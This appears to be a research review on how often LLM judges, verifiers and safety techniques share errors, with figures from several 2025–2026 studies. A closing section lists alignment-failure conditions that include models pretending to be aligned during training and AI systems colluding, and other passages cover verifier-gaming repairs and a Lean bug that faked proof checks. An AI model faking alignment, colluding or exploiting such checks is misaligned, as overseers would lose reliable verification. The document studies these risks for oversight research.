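In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 2.6.

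All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. Weighting the judges by accuracy or combining their votes in more elaborate ways closed at most 11% of such gaps.

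The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset, and better on two others. Panels can still be useful, because finding the best judge requires labelled examples. Qwen3-32B was best on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by giving five open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. The judges assessed which of two answers was better for 1,133 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

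When the researchers ignored the correlation and treated the ten votes on each pair as independent, they underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.9. In up to 28% of their comparisons, this made a difference between two systems appear statistically significant when it wasn't.

Greater accuracy did not make the judges' errors more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models. Combining five open-weight judges with six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, twice that of the six alone. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three strongest judges, because the open-weight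 judges were much less accurate.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. For example, if every judge is wrong on 30% of items and the correlation between their errors is 0.43, no panel can have more than 2.3 effective judges, but two such panels can still have majority votes that differ greatly in accuracy.

| Pattern of errors | Items on which a very large panel is wrong |
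|---|---|
| Half the items are easy, and each judge has a 60% chance of error on the others | 50% |
| Every judge is wrong on 15.5% of items and has a 17% chance of error on the others | 15.5% |

In the first pattern, voting raises the error rate from 30% to 50%, because most judges are wrong on every hard item. In the second, voting removes all the scattered errors and leaves only those that every judge makes. Predicting the effect of voting requires knowing how many judges are wrong on each item, not just the average correlation between pairs of judges.

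### Why another study found little overlap

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. In it, LLM judges checked whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met a specific requirement. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% for research and 21% for coding. Peng and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low and conclude that strong judges aren't interchangeable.

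The contradiction comes partly from the measure. The table describes two judges that each err on 10% of cases, both when their errors are unrelated and when they have the correlation of 0.4 given at the start of this section.

| Measure | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one judge's errors that the other also makes | 10% | 46% |
| Cases both get wrong, as a share of cases at least one gets wrong | 5% | 30% |
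| Joint errors, relative to chance | 1.0 times | 4.6 times |
| Cases in which both are right or both are wrong | 82% | 89% |

Overlap between sets usually means the measure in the second row. If it does here, three judges with these accuracies would overlap by chance about 4% on research and 7% on coding. The observed overlaps are three to four times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. One judge would then repeat 28% of another's errors on research and 34% on coding. If overlap instead means the share of one judge's errors that another repeats, the correlation is about 0.1.

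A real difference remains, because the same overlap measure would give about 42% for Hossain and colleagues' three strongest judges. The format may explain some of it. A judge that checks a requirement can be strict or lenient, while one that must pick the better of two answers can't. Strict judges mostly make wrong rejections and lenient ones mostly make wrong acceptances. Two judges can't make these opposite errors on the same case, so a strict judge and a lenient one share fewer errors. Peng and colleagues found this difference in strictness on coding, where GPT-5.4 was strict and the other two judges were more lenient.

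A checker can therefore have low overall error overlap with another judge and still catch none of the bad outputs that judge accepts. Suppose a strict judge wrongly rejects eight outputs and wrongly accepts two, while a lenient judge wrongly rejects two and wrongly accepts eight. If they share as many errors as possible, the overlap is only 25% (4 of 16 distinct errors), yet the lenient judge accepts both of the bad outputs that the strict one let through. For a filter, the overlap in wrong acceptances matters most, and a single figure for all errors doesn't show it.

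The choice of items matters too. Peng and colleagues removed subjective or ambiguous requirements, and two groups of people labelled each remaining case before a final review of their disagreements. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. The models also differed between the studies, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

### Shared ignorance, shared taste and faulty instructions

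Two checkers may share an error because neither knows a relevant fact, both prefer the same style, or both follow the same faulty instructions. A record of which checker was wrong on which item doesn't show which of these was the cause, since all three can lead both checkers to err on the same items.

With code, people can read the programs to find out why they failed. Ron and colleagues could distinguish the circle mistake, which is a gap in geometrical understanding, from an ambiguity in the specification, which didn't settle which of two ways to measure an angle a program should use. The two ways are mathematically equivalent but can give different results after rounding, and some programs failed because they didn't use the same one as the reference program. The paper's abstract emphasises hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the main problem was the circle mistake, which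 was an error in the programs.

The medical study provides good evidence of shared ignorance, or at least shared misperception, because the models repeated their errors without seeing their earlier answers. It doesn't rule out some preference for familiar wording. Goel and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because a judge might accept a similar model's wrong answer either because it makes the same mistake or because it favors the way the explanation is written. Controlling for accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, but rewriting the wrong answers in another model's style would help.

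Wrong benchmark labels can make independent judges appear to share errors. Suppose two judges make errors independently, but 2% of a benchmark's yes-or-no labels are wrong. If each judge is actually right 70% of the time, the apparent correlation between their errors is about 0.01. If each is right 95% of the time, it is 0.25, because wrong labels account for a much larger share of their apparent errors.

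Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the finding that better models share more errors. If about 5% of the labels were wrong, that alone could produce the whole correlation of 0.56 among Hossain and colleagues' three strongest judges. The researchers tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the open-weight judges, which were right only 63% of the time, and the calculation predicts little effect at that accuracy. A better test would be to have people recheck the pairs that all three strong judges got "wrong".

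Taste is a more likely explanation on their second dataset, which concerns the safety of answers. The three strongest judges matched the human label on only 71% of pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At those rates, two of these judges would both choose the answer the annotators rejected on about a fifth of the pairs. The judges may share a standard of safety that differs from the annotators', and we can't tell from the data which standard is better.

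The measured correlation doesn't include errors that the reference shares with the programs or judges. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 27 programs and their reference program might share a fault, though they thought it very unlikely. In that case, every program would have produced the same wrong output, and the experiment would have counted it as a success.

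## What makes a check catch errors that the generator misses?

A check is most useful when it isn't affected by whatever caused the mistake. If a model lost track of an instruction, a second look may be enough to correct the mistake. If the model misreads medical scans, it will probably misread the scan again, but a biopsy provides evidence that doesn't depend on reading the scan.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

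A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in its input, which can lead it to the same conclusion again. A new conversation removes that text but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. A different model may know different things, but even different companies may train their models on much the same text.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mixture of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Each had five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

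| Reviewer | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1 |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 21.7 |
| Claude, new conversation | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 |

Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the review in a new one, and it was worse.

The reviewers often found different errors. In the first run, Claude in a new conversation found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, of which 35 (41%) were found by both. Two Claude reviews together found only 64. But on the 29 pieces where the pairs could be compared, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 found 82, which wasn't a significant difference. Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.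 Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the total only from 85 to 87.

GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that Claude had found but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. If the two reviewers' findings had been independent, both figures would have been about 43%.

Song matched the number of reviews but not the computation they used, and recorded token counts only for the Gemini models, so the experiment can't show which pair finds more errors with the same amount of computation. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it relied partly on Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 first-run reviews were in English.

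A more basic limitation is that Claude inserted the errors itself, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes unknowingly. Song also reanalysed an older dataset of mistakes models made in their own answers. In that dataset, pairing the original model with a different one found 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the original model, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

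### Disagreement as a warning

Two models' disagreement can show which answers need a closer look, even if neither model is reliable enough to settle the question. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then calculate how surprising the answer is to the second model:

$$\text{cross-model perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

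Here x is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_v is the probability that the second model gives to each token. A one-token answer has a perplexity of 50 if the second model gives it a probability of 2%, and 1.25 if the probability is 80%.

Cross-model perplexity is meant to catch confident mistakes, which the first model's own uncertainty can't reveal. Gorbett and Jana measured how often a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, where 50% is chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 73% and the first model's uncertainty averaged 59%. The second model didn't have to be much larger. The figures were 90% and 50% when OLMo-7B answered and Qwen2.5-7B read the answers.

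But a second model isn't always better. On one version of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's perplexity on its own answers scored 89% as an error check, compared with 77% for Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers.

The method takes little compute because the second model reads the answer without writing anything. Having it write its own answer for comparison can work better but takes ten to a hundred times as much compute per question.

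If the second model makes the same mistake and gives the wrong answer a probability of 80%, the perplexity is only 1.25, so the check misses the error. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters. Stronger models tend to share more of their errors, at least on multiple-choice questions, so disagreement between them may reveal fewer errors.

### Asking about what is missing

A reviewer can point to a contradiction or an invented fact in the text, but can only notice a missing step by working out what should have been there.

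In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) checked explanations of moral judgements about images for errors. They then removed an essential step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. A language-model judge looked for errors in the explanations under three instructions.

| Instruction to the judge | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms on sound explanations |
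|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Look for these three types, with definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the types of error more than doubled the detection of omissions without adding false alarms. The extra instruction about missing premises improved detection much less and added many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations lack an essential step and the rest are sound. With the error types defined, the check finds 79 of the omissions and raises 180 false alarms. With the extra instruction as well, it finds 11 more omissions and raises 270 more false alarms.

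Repeating the same check worked much less well than asking a better question. When Park and colleagues ran a model's check five times on each explanation, 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five runs. But to write a better question, someone has to suspect the type of error in advance, so a checklist based on past failures may not help with a new kind.

### Running, measuring and inspecting

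Running a program shows what it does on particular inputs, which a reviewer might misjudge from the code. But a test can miss an error if its expected result is wrong. Suppose a shop gives a discount to customers aged 65 and over, and the model writing the program misreads this as "over 65". If the same model writes the test, the expected result for a 65-year-old may be full price, and the faulty program will pass.

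Tests written by other authors can be incomplete too. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for incorrect software repairs the tests would still accept. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software faults. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

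A measurement can also provide information that neither model had, but only about what it measures. Timing a program shows whether it is fast on the chosen inputs, not whether its answers are right.

Human reviewers can have some of the same weaknesses as a model, and both can easily overlook the same missing step. Park and colleagues showed their explanations to 800 people, who reported an error in 39% of those with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. Rewriting the explanations in a confident tone reduced detection across all error types from 47% to 41%. The participants were crowdworkers answering one yes-or-no question about a single explanation, so experts with more time might do better.

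### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what people intended, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that customers can never overdraw their accounts. Someone writes the new balance as the old balance minus the withdrawal, using Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 instead of the −1 the bank needs. Lean will then accept a valid proof that the balance is never negative, even if the program lets customers withdraw more than they have.

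A wrong statement can also pass if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, one statement included a condition that nothing could satisfy, so a short proof could exploit the contradiction without doing any combinatorics. Formal statements can also omit part of the task. One problem required proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but its Lean version covered only the inequality.

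Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. Mechanical proof, such as a counterexample to the statement, confirmed 398 of them. These figures aren't an error rate, because many problems appear in several variants and some warnings are false alarms.

It is therefore worth trying to disprove a statement, or to derive a contradiction from its assumptions, before trusting a proof of it. But the bank's statement would pass both tests, so someone who understands the intended problem still has to read it. Gupta and Joshi report that in one system that translated answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the approved answers were correct.

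The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could make a proof appear successful even though the kernel had not checked it in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Checking is easy because the answer provides its own evidence. A literature review doesn't provide evidence that it includes every relevant study, so a checker may have to repeat the whole search to find out whether one is missing.

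Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each verifier read a solution, wrote out its own reasoning and accepted or rejected the answer without seeing the correct one.

Problem difficulty mainly affected how verifiers treated correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how well verifiers detected wrong answers.

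Gupta and Joshi report that as generators got stronger, the share of their wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. Suppose 10% of a strong generator's answers are wrong and the verifier accepts all the correct ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it rejects only 17%, the figure is 8.4%, close to the 10% with no check.

Strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they are more convincing. Another possible explanation is that strong generators fail only on hard problems, where checking is also hard, but Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between difficulty and the detection of wrong answers.

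A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved the results much. A verifier can help a weak generator more. When GPT-4o checked the answers, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 shrank by 76%.

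All of these models are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The study also compares different generators instead of following one through training, so it can't show how quickly a verifier would lose its value as a single generator improved.

### Checking the checker

A checker used to test another checker needs testing too, so the process must eventually rely on labels that people have some other reason to trust, such as those from an exact calculation or an expert's careful inspection. It is acceptable for these labels to be slow and expensive to produce, because only a sample of outputs needs them.

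The most useful number to estimate is the checker's miss rate, which is the fraction of this generator's wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Auditors label a random sample of outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts, then calculate the fraction of the wrong ones that the checker accepted. Inspecting only the outputs that the checker rejected can't reveal any misses.

The precision depends on how many errors the sample contains. The table shows the intervals for a checker that misses 20% of those errors, if 10% of the generator's outputs are wrong. They are calculated with Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions.

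| Errors in the sample | Outputs to label | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6% to 51% |
| 50 | 500 | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 15% to 26% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 16% to 24% |

A sample with 100 errors is enough to distinguish a checker that misses a fifth of them from one that misses half. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 100 errors means labeling about 10,000 outputs.

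If a checker's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all m errors in a sample is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. Catching 30 errors out of 30 therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300 errors with no misses.

Planting errors, as Song did, avoids most of the labelling. But this only measures how often the check misses planted errors, and the generator's own mistakes may be harder to find.

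A few mistakes in the trusted labels can also distort the estimated miss rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the checker misses 20 of them. If the auditors find every error but also mark 2% of the good outputs as wrong, they add 18 false errors, which the checker rightly accepted. The measured miss rate is then 38 out of 118, or 32% instead of 20%. If the auditors instead overlook 10 of the 20 errors that the checker missed, the measured miss rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. The second mistake is more dangerous because it makes the checker look better than it is, and it is likely when auditors and checker tend to miss the same kinds of error.

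An estimate also no longer holds when the generator changes, as the fall from 68% to 17% shows. And a random sample will probably miss a very rare flaw, even one that a generator could learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend deliberately attacking model-based verifiers as well as measuring their ordinary error rates.

### Do different safety techniques fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the question from individual checks to whole methods of making AI systems safe. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several protections in the hope that at least one will work. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the combination still fails 10% of the time.

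Dung and Mai consider seven techniques. Three are close to current practice: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

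They then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

- The technique costs more than developers will pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Evaluating work is not much easier than doing it.
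- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

The three techniques closest to current practice share five of these weaknesses. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Four of the seven techniques depend on evaluation being easier than generation, so all four would weaken at once if verifiers continue to fall further behind as generators get stronger.

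Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. Their summary table shows few weaknesses for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but both require a lot of resources.

A shared weakness is weaker evidence than a measured correlation that two techniques fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so two techniques can have the same weakness in the table and still fail in different cases. Cost is also a different kind of problem, because it may keep a technique from being used but doesn't make it less safe when it is used.

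Some of the judgements are uncertain too. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. Their judgement that debate resists deception relies on proofs with idealised assumptions, and they knew of no state-of-the-art model trained with debate. They call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail under different conditions.

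When developers add a second protection, how often it fails alongside the first matters more than how often it fails overall. Suppose the first protection fails 10% of the time. If the second fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, that chance is only 2%.
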